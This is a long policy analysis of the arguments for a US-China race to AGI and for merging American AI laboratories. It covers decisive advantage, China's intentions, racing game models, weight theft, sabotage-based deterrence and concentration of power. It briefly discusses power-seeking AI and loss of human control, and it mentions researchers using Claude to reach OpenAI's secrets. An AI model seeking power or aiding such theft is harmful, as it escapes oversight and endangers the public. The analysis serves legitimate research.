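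The value of a lead depends on how much military progress speeds up. If military technology advanced ten times as fast as usual, a two-year lead would amount to 20 years of ordinary progress, about the gap between the two sides in the Gulf War, and a three-month lead would amount to two and a half years. For three months to be worth 20 years, progress would have to be 80 times as fast as usual. But Aschenbrenner thinks a few months could be enough if the intelligence explosion is rapid, because the first superintelligent systems might disable an opponent's forces by hacking them before anyone had built new weapons.

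Most military inventions, however, need factories. Sceptics such as the political scientist James Fearon point out that brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research by Ding and Dafoe, who infer from earlier general-purpose technologies that countries are unlikely to turn advances in AI into military dominance quickly. An army needs drones in large numbers, and robotics has progressed more slowly than software. Aschenbrenner answers that robots will eventually build the factories as well as the weapons. They might, but a rival could see an industrial build-up of that size from space and would have time to react.

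An attack on nuclear forces would have to succeed far more completely than the attack on Iraq's tanks did. Aschenbrenner expects better sensors to find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones to sabotage them, and missile defences to stop any remaining missiles. He cites Iran's attack on Israel, in which the defenders reportedly intercepted 99 percent of 300 missiles. At the same rate, three out of 300 nuclear warheads would get through. Rendall and colleagues report Fearon's argument that countermeasures could defeat such methods, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures.

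Fearon also asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that is, by hypothesis, beyond what people can now conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to imagine and still be real. Before modern medicine nobody could have conceived of viruses, yet biological warfare became possible. Their answer is a good reason not to dismiss superintelligence, but it doesn't make a successful disarming strike likely or give planners in Washington grounds for counting on one.

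A country with a very powerful AI might still be unable to dominate one whose AI is only slightly worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this with numbered levels of capability. A country at level 30 might be able to overpower one at level 15 but not one just behind it. Rivals can also stay close by training their own models on the answers of the leader's model, stealing its weights or sabotaging the leader's data centres. An intelligence explosion could still open a wider gap, but it would also make the systems harder for people to control, and no government would have the advantage if none controlled the most powerful AI.

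Premise 1 therefore requires a combination of a large jump in capability, a lead that rivals can't close, weapons or cyberattacks that work the first time, and continued human control. With stakes this high, a government could reasonably worry about even a modest chance of that combination. But the whole argument is urgent only if the premise holds, because if AI brings great benefits but no decisive advantage, the country in second place can catch up later. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that countries compete over economic growth, but nobody calls this a GDP race because it has no finish line.

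### Is China racing?

China's leaders want the country to be strong in AI. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of making China a world leader in the field by 2030. According to Johnson (2025), Xi Jinping urged the Politburo in April 2025 to "win the advantage", and local governments have run AGI initiatives since 2020. Johnson argues that the Communist Party treats frontier research and everyday applications as goals that support each other, so it is not indifferent to AGI. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in early 2025 seems to have surprised the country's leaders and made them more confident.

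Wanting to lead in AI is different from rushing to build AGI first, and there is little evidence that China is rushing. The Wire China reports that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent, and that the country's top leaders have not made it a national priority. Kyle Chan finds in Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about AGI, but that policymakers and the industry as a whole care more about making models efficient, getting people to use them and putting AI into physical machines. Chan gave the same assessment in testimony to a House committee in April 2026.

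Chan explains this partly by Beijing's priorities and partly by a shortage of chips and capital. If China's leaders prefer useful applications, that preference could continue after the shortage ends, but if they are only making the best of too few chips, they may start racing once they have enough. American Affairs argues that China's leaders may sincerely understand the competition differently, and warns American readers against assuming that China has simply settled for less.

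Computing power is a better guide than spending to who can train a frontier model. By Segal's figures for May 2025, the American share of the world's GPU cluster performance was five times the Chinese share. Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because money can go to research and applications rather than data centres.

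The gap in computing has lasted. Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that China could close it, because it could already make fairly advanced chips and had added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. The commission's 2026 report still found a significant gap and attributed it mainly to American export controls, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), which relays a CNBC report. The commission also found that the Chinese military was actively seeking Nvidia's best chips. Triolo says the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian and have little or no connection to the military. This is compatible with the commission's finding, since the military could want the chips for its own systems.

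Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concluded in 2025 that no AGI race was under way. Governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries, and developers let anyone download many of the leading models. Some of this evidence has since weakened. Alibaba's newest flagship model is closed, though possibly for commercial reasons. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still saw nothing like the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. They noted that Washington had repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by allowing some sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, which would be odd if it believed it was in a race for survival. In November, however, a rule on remote access to chips tightened the controls.

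### Who promoted the idea of a race

American technology companies have warned of a Chinese lead for years, often while seeking government money or opposing regulation. The Transformer article gives many examples, drawing on a study its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell. In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about the misuse of Facebook users' data, he told them that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. The defence contractors Palantir and Scale AI cited China when they called for a larger Pentagon budget for AI, and both won large contracts. The day after President Trump's inauguration in 2025, Wang bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that America had to win "the AI War".

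Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that the method was an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Zuckerberg used it to seek lighter regulation, Palantir to seek contracts, and Anthropic to seek tighter export controls, which reduce chipmakers' sales. Because the same story was used to support such different policies, it can't do much to show which of them is right.

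Besides commercial pressure, Transformer describes officials and researchers who sincerely believed that AGI was close and that the first country to build it would dominate. They helped shape the Biden administration's 2022 controls on chip exports. The foundation Open Philanthropy funded some of this research and is also Transformer's main funder, so the article criticises people close to its own backers.

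Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further in a separate study, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, concluding that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). He relies on public statements and public evidence about investment, so he could miss a secret programme. China would find it difficult to run a large one on the chips it has, but a small one might escape notice.

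### If China changed its mind

Supporters of a race can accept all this evidence and reply that intentions can change faster than a lead can be rebuilt. The Politburo could change its policy in an afternoon, while power stations, chip factories and experienced research teams take years to build. Aschenbrenner makes this reply. He claimed that China would make an all-out effort once its leaders understood what was at stake, not that it was already making one. His example is Google, which seemed far behind OpenAI in late 2022 and was a serious challenger a year and a half later.

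If Google could catch up that quickly, China might too, but so might the United States if it fell behind. Losing the lead would be irreversible only if an intelligence explosion had already begun, so this reply relies on premise 1. It also supports preparation more clearly than haste, because a country can build power stations, protect its laboratories and monitor a rival's supply of chips without rushing its safety tests.

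Racing could also cause the change of mind it is meant to guard against. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model racing as a simple game. They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side, racing alone 4, mutual racing 2 and restraint alone 0. They then lower mutual racing to 1 because of the catastrophes it could cause, and racing alone to 3 because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage. They conclude that racing is no longer dominant, meaning better whatever the rival does.

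With those payoffs, however, racing is never worse than restraint, and it is better whenever the rival races. A government therefore has reason to hold back only if it thinks doing so will make the rival more likely to hold back too. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the rival holds back if the government races. Racing then yields 1.4 on average, and restraint yields more only if it raises the chance that the rival holds back above about 47 percent.

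Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give two reasons to expect a large effect. A state that races persuades its rival that racing is necessary, and a state that does not race can still use diplomacy or deterrence to stop the other from starting. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose one form of deterrence, in which each side threatens to sabotage any project that comes close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might gain time but could also end in missile strikes on data centres. They add that human extinction might be far worse than domination by a rival. If so, a state should rank mutual racing below holding back alone, and racing would lose its advantage even against a rival that was certain to race.

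Premise 2 also assumes that being first keeps the rival from gaining the advantage, which may not be true if the rival can steal the model. Aschenbrenner fears that China could steal the weights of an American system that automates AI research, run it with less caution and reach superintelligence first. Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, examine the vulnerabilities that could allow such a theft, from the hardware supply chain to the vetting of staff. Until a laboratory fixes them, a capable thief can steal every advance it makes, so speeding up American research may speed up Chinese research too.

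### Does it matter who wins?

Premise 3 is easy to accept as a claim about national interest, because no country wants a rival to be able to dictate to it. But the same reasoning applies to China as to the United States, so it gives both governments a reason to race without giving the rest of the world a reason to prefer either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish this claim from the moral claim that the world would be better off if a particular country won. People who make the moral claim usually argue that a liberal democracy would be less likely to abuse a decisive advantage, and that it might leave other countries alone or use its power to spread democracy.

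Aschenbrenner says that he doesn't know what the right values are, so his moral argument relies on trust in societies that can experiment, compete and correct their mistakes, not on Americans having better values. A dictator with superintelligence could end all of that. Past dictatorships fell to coups and revolts, but robot police would obey any order, and near-perfect lie detection would expose dissenters before they could organise. He cites the detention of a million Uyghurs and the suppression of Hong Kong's freedoms as evidence of how the Chinese Communist Party already uses its power. He admits that he doesn't know how it would behave abroad, but its record at home is still relevant because a decisive advantage would give it power over people everywhere.

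The argument favours the United States because of its institutions, so it applies only while the United States has them. Elections and courts restrain a government partly because soldiers, officials and workers can refuse to cooperate. AI that could do their jobs would weaken that restraint in the United States as well as in China. Rendall and colleagues object that an American monopoly on superintelligence could produce a dictator at home.

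If that happened, and if an American dictatorship would be as bad for the world as a Chinese one, the moral reason for wanting the United States to win would disappear. Suppose that several American laboratories together have an 80 percent chance of beating China, and that American democracy would then have a 70 percent chance of surviving. The chance that a democracy ends up in control is 56 percent. If merging the laboratories raised the chance of winning to 90 percent but lowered democracy's chance of surviving to 50 percent, that figure would fall to 45 percent. These numbers are invented, but anyone who wants a merger for the sake of democracy has to estimate both the chance of winning and the chance that democracy survives.

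Amodei's coalition might be less vulnerable to the failure of one member, because other democracies could resist an American government that turned authoritarian. But they could do so only if they had frontier AI capability of their own. American companies hold so much of that capability that a coalition would at first add allies but few independent holders of power.

### From the first three premises to racing

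A race might still be the wrong response even if AI would be decisive, China would otherwise get it, and a Chinese victory would be much worse. Rendall and colleagues name three risks of racing: the United States could lose, the race could start a war, or humans could lose control of AI altogether.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would deliberately attack the other's data centres while superintelligence still sounds like science fiction to most politicians. They worry more about a crisis that escalates beyond either side's control. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so a race would raise the stakes of a conflict there. A state falling behind might also hand decisions about nuclear launches to machines. The Soviet "dead hand" system, which automated part of the decision to retaliate, is a precedent.

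Loss of control is a new risk, because no earlier weapon could pursue its own aims. In the 2023 survey, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI systems would emerge by 2043. A race makes governments more likely to accept such a risk. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", and fear that officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control if the alternative were falling behind.

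Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that alignment, making AI do what its designers intend, would remove only one of several dangers. Someone could still use aligned AI to seize power, a rival could start a preventive war, a series of disruptions could overwhelm society, or people could gradually hand over decisions to machines until they no longer governed themselves. Risks that seem tolerable one at a time can add up. If, for illustration, each of the five dangers, including misalignment, had an independent 5 percent chance of leading to catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 23 percent.

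Supporters of faster development answer that safety researchers need advanced models, both to study and to help with the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this may be true of the technical problem, but point out that a race shortens the time available to study each model before the next replaces it. Safety tests also lose much of their value in a race, because a warning helps only if the developer can stop without falling too far behind. The other dangers call for laws and treaties, which take time however good the models are.

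Aschenbrenner agrees that a close race would be dangerous, and concludes that the United States should try to get well ahead. With a lead of two years rather than two months, it could stop for six months at a critical point to make its systems safe. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer to share the benefits with China and not interfere in Chinese affairs if China accepted limits on dangerous AI. He considers an earlier treaty unrealistic because either side could gain too much by breaking it.

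Rendall and colleagues find two weak points in this plan. It depends on China watching the United States pull ahead without attacking, and then accepting American terms. It also depends on the American government using its lead to work on safety, and the Trump administration has shown little concern for alignment. In a country with several leading laboratories, a laboratory that pauses alone may also lose its place to a domestic competitor. Aschenbrenner thinks competing companies would struggle to slow down together, which is one reason he expects the government to take charge.

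## Whether one project would be faster and safer than several

Premise 4 of the rivalry argument is that concentrating frontier AI capability makes a country more likely to be first, or safer on the way. Merging the laboratories might do this by pooling their computing power, ending the race between them, or making their secrets easier to guard. Hadshar and Davidson examine all three in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note from Forethought, which studies the arrival of very advanced AI. They call development centralised when only one project does pre-training, the initial training that gives a model its general abilities, so several developers working under strict common rules don't count.

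### How much faster a merged project could be

Companies that divide a country's chips among themselves each train a smaller model than they could train together. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for the research institute Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) imagine an American project with most of the industry's chips and a budget comparable to that of the Apollo moon programme. They calculate that by the end of 2027 it could train a model with about 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations. That is 10,000 times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2023, and about 500 times the most any developer had used by July 2025.

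Berg and Ho check the figure in two ways. First, at its peak, Apollo cost about 0.8 percent of American GDP a year, which would be $244 billion today. Three years of spending at that rate would pay for a 100-day training run of 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. Second, if Nvidia's sales stay on trend, the United States will have the equivalent of 27 million of its H100 chips, enough for 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. Those chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho think the government could secure that much power, because power companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027 and emergency laws would let the government give the project priority.

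The whole programme would put training about two years ahead of its previous trend, but only part of that gain requires a merger, because a government can also spend Apollo-sized sums through several companies. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling alone would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power, putting training about one year ahead. That gain would come only once, since the same chips can't be pooled again. The merged project would also have to take chips away from paying customers, because the 27 million chips include those that run finished models.

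An extra year's worth of computing may not produce a model a year sooner. Developers test a new design at small scale before a large training run, and more chips do little to speed up some of that testing. Berg and Ho suggest that this is partly why GPT-4.5 took OpenAI longer than expected. They also warn that a national project might start during a war, for example over Taiwan, and that such a war would make it harder for Nvidia to supply all the chips.

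China could pool its chips too. Berg and Ho's estimate implies that the largest American project had between a fifth and a quarter of the country's AI computing power in 2025. By Segal's figures for that year, the United States had 75 percent of the world total and China 15 percent, so the largest American project would have had 15 to 19 percent, about as much as all of China. If only China merged its laboratories, the two countries' largest projects would be roughly equal. If both merged, the American project would be five times as large, the same ratio as today if the two industries are equally fragmented. These figures are rough and come from sources that measure slightly different things. They give the United States a good reason to be ready to merge quickly if China does, but a weaker reason to merge first.

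Forethought adds two reasons why a merger might slow American research. A project of that size would probably be more bureaucratic, and fewer independent teams would produce fewer new ideas. Forethought doesn't estimate the size of either effect, so it is hard to say how much of the year they would use up. But if the director of a merged project backs the wrong method, no competitor is there to try a better one.

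Some people think this debate is pointless because rising costs will leave only one developer anyway. Forethought replies that high costs favour fewer developers but not necessarily one. If AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, two companies can split the revenue and both make a profit. Antitrust law also discourages monopoly, and a government that wants AI for defence can buy it from contractors, as it buys aircraft.

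### Racing between laboratories at home

A laboratory with close competitors has a reason to cut its safety tests short. A merger would remove the competitors, but Forethought expects this to help less than it first appears to. Teams inside one project can still race each other, and regulation can slow several companies at once, as with the pause Amodei suggested between one model and the next, so that none falls behind by waiting.

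Competition can also make AI safer. Companies have an incentive to look for faults in each other's systems, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to sell safer products if customers can tell the difference. Critics of Forethought's analysis reply that laboratories have shared little of the safety research that would help a competitor's products, and that hardly anyone outside the laboratories could judge a technical proof that an AI is safe. Customers have a selfish reason to avoid an assistant that deceives them, and they could rely on a public testing body, as they do with medicines. But they have much less reason to pay for protection against a disaster that would mostly hurt other people.

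Critics also argue that more projects mean more risk even if nobody hurries, because each project that builds a very powerful AI might fail to control it. If each of three laboratories has an independent 10 percent chance of losing control, the chance that at least one does is about 27 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single project.

This calculation assumes that the laboratories' failures are unrelated. If all three use similar methods, they will tend to succeed or fail together, and the combined risk will be closer to 10 percent. A single project also takes the risk again with each new generation of models. More laboratories also mean more chances to find a reliable way to control AI. If each has a 40 percent chance of finding one, the chance that at least one of three does is 78 percent, and the others could then copy it.

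The number of projects matters less than whether one failure does more damage than one success can repair. Limited harm favours having several projects, because a laboratory that demonstrates a new danger, or a fix for it, can change how the whole industry works. If a single uncontrolled system could design a weapon that killed millions, a success elsewhere might come too late, and the critics' case for fewer attempts would be much stronger.

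### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman show mathematically how competition can erode safety. In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a less capable team can win by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

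A team values its own working AI at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's working AI at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0, and considers another team's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable team wins, and its level of safety is

*s* = Δ / *e*, up to a maximum of 1,

where Δ is the gap in capability between the winner and the runner-up.

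Suppose the gap is 0.1 and enmity is 0.5, so the winner's safety is 0.2. To overtake, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.1. It would then have almost a 10 percent chance of a working AI, which it values at 1, for an expected value of almost 0.1. If it lets the leader win, it has a 20 percent chance of an outcome it values at 0.5, which is also worth 0.1, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up would gain by overtaking, so the leader has to take this much risk to stay ahead.

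To see what a merger might do, suppose that each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The table gives the average chance that the winner avoids a disaster in three cases, under three assumptions about what the teams know. These results were calculated for this report using the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, and do not appear in their paper.

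| | Five teams, enmity 0.5 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Two teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No team knows any capability, even its own** | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| **Each team knows only its own** | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| **Every team knows all capabilities** | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.33 |

In the bottom row, going from five teams to two raises average safety from 0.33 to 0.58, because the average gap between the top two teams grows from one sixth to one third. If the merger also raises enmity to 0.75, safety is 0.44, and if it doubles enmity, safety falls back to 0.33. So a merger can improve safety even if it makes the rivalry somewhat more bitter, but the benefit shrinks as enmity rises.

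Merging teams could increase enmity even if nobody's feelings changed. If four of the five teams were American companies and the fifth were Chinese, the American companies would probably mind losing to each other less than losing to China. Merging the four would leave only the more hostile rivalry, between the American project and the Chinese team.

The table also assumes that a merged team is no more capable than a typical company. If it is as capable as the best of the four companies that formed it, safety in the bottom row becomes 0.62 at an enmity of 0.5 and 0.37 at an enmity of 1. The merger then looks a little better, but enmity still affects safety far more than the added capability does.

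Teams are more careful when they have no idea where they stand, because they can't tell whether taking a risk would win them the race. This doesn't favour a secret national project, because such a project would know its own capability. The middle row describes that case better, and safety there is never higher than when everyone knows everything. In that row, merging teams can also raise the risk. If skill matters far more than risk-taking, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. With capabilities between 0 and 6 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 2 percent with two teams and about 0.5 percent with five.

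Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. They also recommend building trust between nations, and mention joint projects as one way to reduce enmity. A joint American and Chinese project might do both, whereas a merger of American companies reduces the number of teams without building trust with China.

The model is simple, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge. All teams are equally hostile to each other, chance alone determines their capabilities, and they choose their safety levels simultaneously instead of reacting to each other over several years. Teams can't steal from or attack each other. The only source of danger is skimping on safety, so a team without competitors would be perfectly safe, whereas a real laboratory could take every precaution it knew of and still fail. The model helps show that the number of competitors and their hostility both matter, but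 its percentages aren't forecasts.

### Protecting the secrets

Merging projects could improve information security, the protection of model weights and research methods from theft. A merged project would have fewer security systems that could fail and more money to spend on each. If it worked closely with the government, it could also use the government's best protection. Forethought accepts these points and expects a single project's weights to be harder to steal.

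But a rival would also try harder to steal from a single project. By gathering the country's best researchers in one place, a government shows foreign intelligence services where to look, and they may attack before the defences are ready. A merger could also give spies more people to bribe or threaten, if the project grew larger than the companies it replaced combined.

Critics answer that a thief needs to break into only one laboratory, so several laboratories are only as secure as the weakest. If each of three laboratories has a 20 percent chance of losing its weights, the chance that at least one does is 49 percent. A merged project with a 40 percent chance would then be safer overall, even though its risk would be twice that of any single laboratory. This argument is strongest when all three have equally good models. If the least secure laboratory is a year behind, a thief who breaks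 into it gets a model that is a year out of date.

The government could also improve security at the weakest laboratory, either by providing it or by requiring it as a condition of doing business. Forethought thinks companies would meet even very demanding standards because so much money is at stake. Hadshar and Davidson say they are not security experts and would reconsider if it turned out that only a single project could be made secure enough.

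AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes security as "shockingly lax", even at the largest American laboratories. A year later, security researchers used Claude to reach OpenAI's algorithmic secrets. Both are reasons to improve security soon, but neither shows that a merger is the way to do it. OpenAI is already one of the largest and richest laboratories, so size and money evidently aren't enough to secure a laboratory.

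The security benefit of a merger also depends on who is trying to steal the AI. China has more resources than almost any other thief, and a merger would give it a stronger motive. Criminal groups and smaller states have fewer resources, so better defences are more likely to keep them out. Forethought therefore expects a merger to do more to stop dangerous AI from spreading widely than to stop China from stealing it, which weakens the case for merging the laboratories because of China.

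Katzke and Futerman point out that the Manhattan Project itself leaked important information to the Soviet Union. Stricter security measures, such as disconnecting computers from outside networks and closely monitoring employees, are expensive and could drive away the best researchers. They would also tend to concentrate the work in one place, where a single military attack could destroy it.

### Forethought's verdict and a compromise

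Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that centralising would probably do more harm than good, because of the power it would give to a few people. They expect the benefits to be small, because China would speed up and try harder to steal the weights, offsetting much of any American gain, and because the government could regulate and protect several laboratories instead. They stress that they are very uncertain, and that anyone confident that centralising would be good should be less confident.

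Forethought's verdict depends partly on its estimate that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10 percent. It notes that many people put the chance higher. Someone who puts it at 50 percent might accept more concentrated power in return for fewer projects that risk catastrophe, provided a merger really did reduce the risk. Forethought would also change its verdict if China lacked the chips to respond, or if regulating competing laboratories proved hopeless.

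In their view, how well the government designs either arrangement matters more than which one it chooses. A well-run single project could be better than several badly regulated companies, and the reverse is also possible. But a government that can't regulate three companies competently may not be able to run one project competently either.

One compromise is to centralise only the initial training. A single body would train the most powerful models and test them for catastrophic risks. It would then share models close to the best available with several private companies, which would adapt them for particular uses and compete to sell them. The central body could not legally sell services or lobby politicians. Domestic laboratories would no longer race to train the largest model, and customers would still have a choice of supplier.

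This would not change the race with China, and it creates a security problem. If the companies receive copies of the weights, thieves again have several places to steal them from. If the companies can only adapt the models on the central body's computers, the weights stay in one place, but the companies depend entirely on that body for access. The central body would also get each new model first, including any that could do AI research, and would need outside supervision to keep it within its limits.

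Forethought suggests another arrangement, in which several laboratories continue to train their own models but need a central authority's approval before training a much more capable one. The authority would not possess the models, though some critics would still call this centralisation because one authority would decide what anyone may build. If it behaved badly, the laboratories would still have the chips and staff to build AI without it, but they would have to break the law.

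### How a rival might respond

China could respond to a merger by speeding up its own programme, stealing from the American one or trying to sabotage it. Calculations of how much a merger would help often leave out these responses.

The previous evidence suggests that China is not rushing to build AGI, but an American merger might persuade China's leaders to start. They could respond by merging their own laboratories, and Forethought raises the possibility that China would do this faster and more efficiently than the United States. They could also try to slow American work, for example by blockading Taiwan. A larger American lead would in principle leave more time for caution, but politicians who had merged American laboratories to beat China might find it hard to order a pause.

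Katzke and Futerman argue that a US project to build superintelligence faces a dilemma. If China can spy on it successfully, China can keep up. If it can't, it may decide that the only way to avoid defeat is to attack. They consider three ways out and find a problem with each. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race to win. The United States might hide how close it was, but data centres, power use and the movements of researchers are hard to conceal. China might also hold off because it expected to win, but it would expect that only if the race were so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

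Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), call their plan for deterrence by sabotage Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that a state is in danger if its rival is about to build superintelligence, because an uncontrolled superintelligence could threaten everyone and a controlled one would leave the state at the rival's mercy. The state will therefore try to disable the project before it succeeds. If both sides expect this, neither has much to gain from trying to get far ahead.

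Nuclear deterrence works by threatening to retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM works mainly by threatening to make the project fail. The saboteur might begin by secretly corrupting a model's training, then move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends steps to keep the threats from escalating, such as improving communication between the two governments and building data centres far from cities.

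Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang oppose a Manhattan Project for superintelligence because they don't expect China to stand by while the United States finishes one. In one of their scenarios, the American project gets ahead of China and keeps its AI under control, but never produces superintelligence or a decisive weapon. The balance of power barely changes, yet Beijing still treats the attempt as a severe escalation. They think such a project would typically lead to extreme escalation and, at worst, to human extinction.

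Their objection is mainly to the project's purpose. Three companies that openly pursued military dominance with government money would alarm China too. But a government can describe three companies as ordinary businesses, which would be much harder with a single secret project it directs.

### Can a state see the danger in time?

A threat to sabotage dangerous projects works only if each side can recognise one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) makes stability conditional on both sides having enough visibility into the other's projects and enough ability to sabotage them. AI Frontiers doubts that they would have the visibility. Spies and satellites can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms. DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed far less infrastructure than its American competitors. If progress in the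 final stages is very fast, a state may learn of a breakthrough only after it has happened.

False alarms are dangerous too. China might stockpile chips for an ordinary cloud-computing service, and Washington might mistake this for a dash to superintelligence. Suppose that in a given year there is a 5 percent chance that a rival is making such a dash. Suppose that intelligence agencies would detect a real one 80 percent of the time, and would raise a false alarm 10 percent of the time when there was none. About 70 percent of their alarms would then be false. A government that attacked at every alarm would usually attack a project that posed no such threat, but one that waited for better evidence might wait too long. AI Frontiers adds that each side may strike early because it expects the other to do so.

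*Refining MAIM* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), asks when a state should disrupt a rival's AI development. MIRI wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Hendrycks suggests acting once the rival has thousands of AIs doing AI research without human help. He thinks this stage would last for months and that the state could notice and disrupt it. MIRI replies that automation increases gradually, so there may be no moment at which the rival has clearly reached this stage. Hendrycks and his co-authors say that threats could also force a rival to accept inspections, but MIRI finds this circular because a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out its threat.

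MIRI also doubts that sabotage would stop a determined state. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can restore one from before the attack. Stuxnet, a computer worm built to destroy centrifuges, probably damaged only 11 percent of those it could have reached. If sabotage only delays a project, a state that expects world dominance may accept the delay. The saboteur would then have to threaten something worse, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, which would raise the risk of war. MIRI would prefer to draw the line much earlier, at the chip factories and large data centres that frontier AI requires. That line would be easier to monitor, but it would mean giving up or delaying many of AI's benefits.

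Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, respond to such criticism by arguing that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, because no superpower would remain passive while a rival gained an insurmountable lead. They therefore see the useful work as making those threats less likely to start a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum partly agree, because a race also raises the risk of escalation. But they expect deterrence to be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will eventually make dangerous projects harder to stop.

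Merging the laboratories would affect these problems in conflicting ways. AI Frontiers counted at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models in 2025, many of them with several sites. Chinese intelligence would find one project easier to follow, and if China could see that the project was not close to superintelligence, it would have less reason to attack. But military secrecy could hide the project's progress, and one project would also be easier to destroy. MIRI doubts sabotage partly because different organisations run different hardware in different places, and a merger would remove some of that protection. Forethought's central trainer would have the same weakness unless it spread its work over many sites.

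### What simulation games can show

Some researchers study these choices by having people play the parts of governments and AI companies. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues in which states that fell behind regularly went to war. They felt justified because no treaty guaranteed their independence once a rival had the most powerful AI.

MIRI describes a different pattern in two other games, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*. The American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other in secret, which slowed both sides down, but both kept developing AI. In the games that MIRI's analyst took part in, neither cyberattacks nor missile strikes stopped AI development completely. The analyst notes that this is a small sample.

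Wargames can reveal moves that planners have overlooked and show how a reasonable person might come to choose war. They can't show how likely war is, because the players risk nothing and whether a cyberattack succeeds depends on the rules or on the person running the game. Players will learn that sabotage only causes delay if that is what the designers assumed.

Both sets of games are about rivalry between states, so they bear on a merger only indirectly, through how far behind it makes the other side feel. Researchers could test a merger's effect more directly by running the same game many times, half with one American project and half with three American companies, and comparing how often the players representing China attacked. A large difference would be useful evidence, even though the players would not be the people who decide in Beijing.

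## The danger that concentrated capability poses at home

A kingdom that gave its king a large army for defence against its neighbours also gave him a force he could use against his own subjects. Concentrating AI capability to counter a foreign rival poses the same problem. Premise 5 of the rivalry argument is that the dangers of concentration at home are smaller than the danger from the rival, or that the country's institutions can contain them.

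According to Inoguchi's (2008) review of the political theorist Daniel Deudney's *Bounding Power*, Deudney thinks people are secure only when something restrains violence. Anarchy, where there is no common authority, leaves no one to restrain outsiders who might attack, and hierarchy, where order comes from subordination, leaves no one to restrain the ruler. Thomas Hobbes wanted an absolute sovereign to rescue people from anarchy, while John Locke wanted to enlarge their freedom without losing law and order. Deudney draws his own answer from republicanism, an old tradition of thought about self-government. He calls it "negarchy", an order in which holders of power restrain each other.

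Andy Hall writes in *The Enlightened Absolutists* that the Greek scholar Polybius thought the Roman Republic was stable because its consuls, senate and popular assemblies could check one another, not simply because Romans were virtuous.

Deudney expects modern technology to push countries towards some form of global union. Inoguchi objects that a remedy for anarchy can make hierarchy worse, and that Deudney doesn't make clear how countries could unite without much violence or a rigid hierarchy. A country that merges its AI laboratories for protection faces a similar problem on a smaller scale. The merger immediately gives a few people great power, while restraints on them may come later or not at all.

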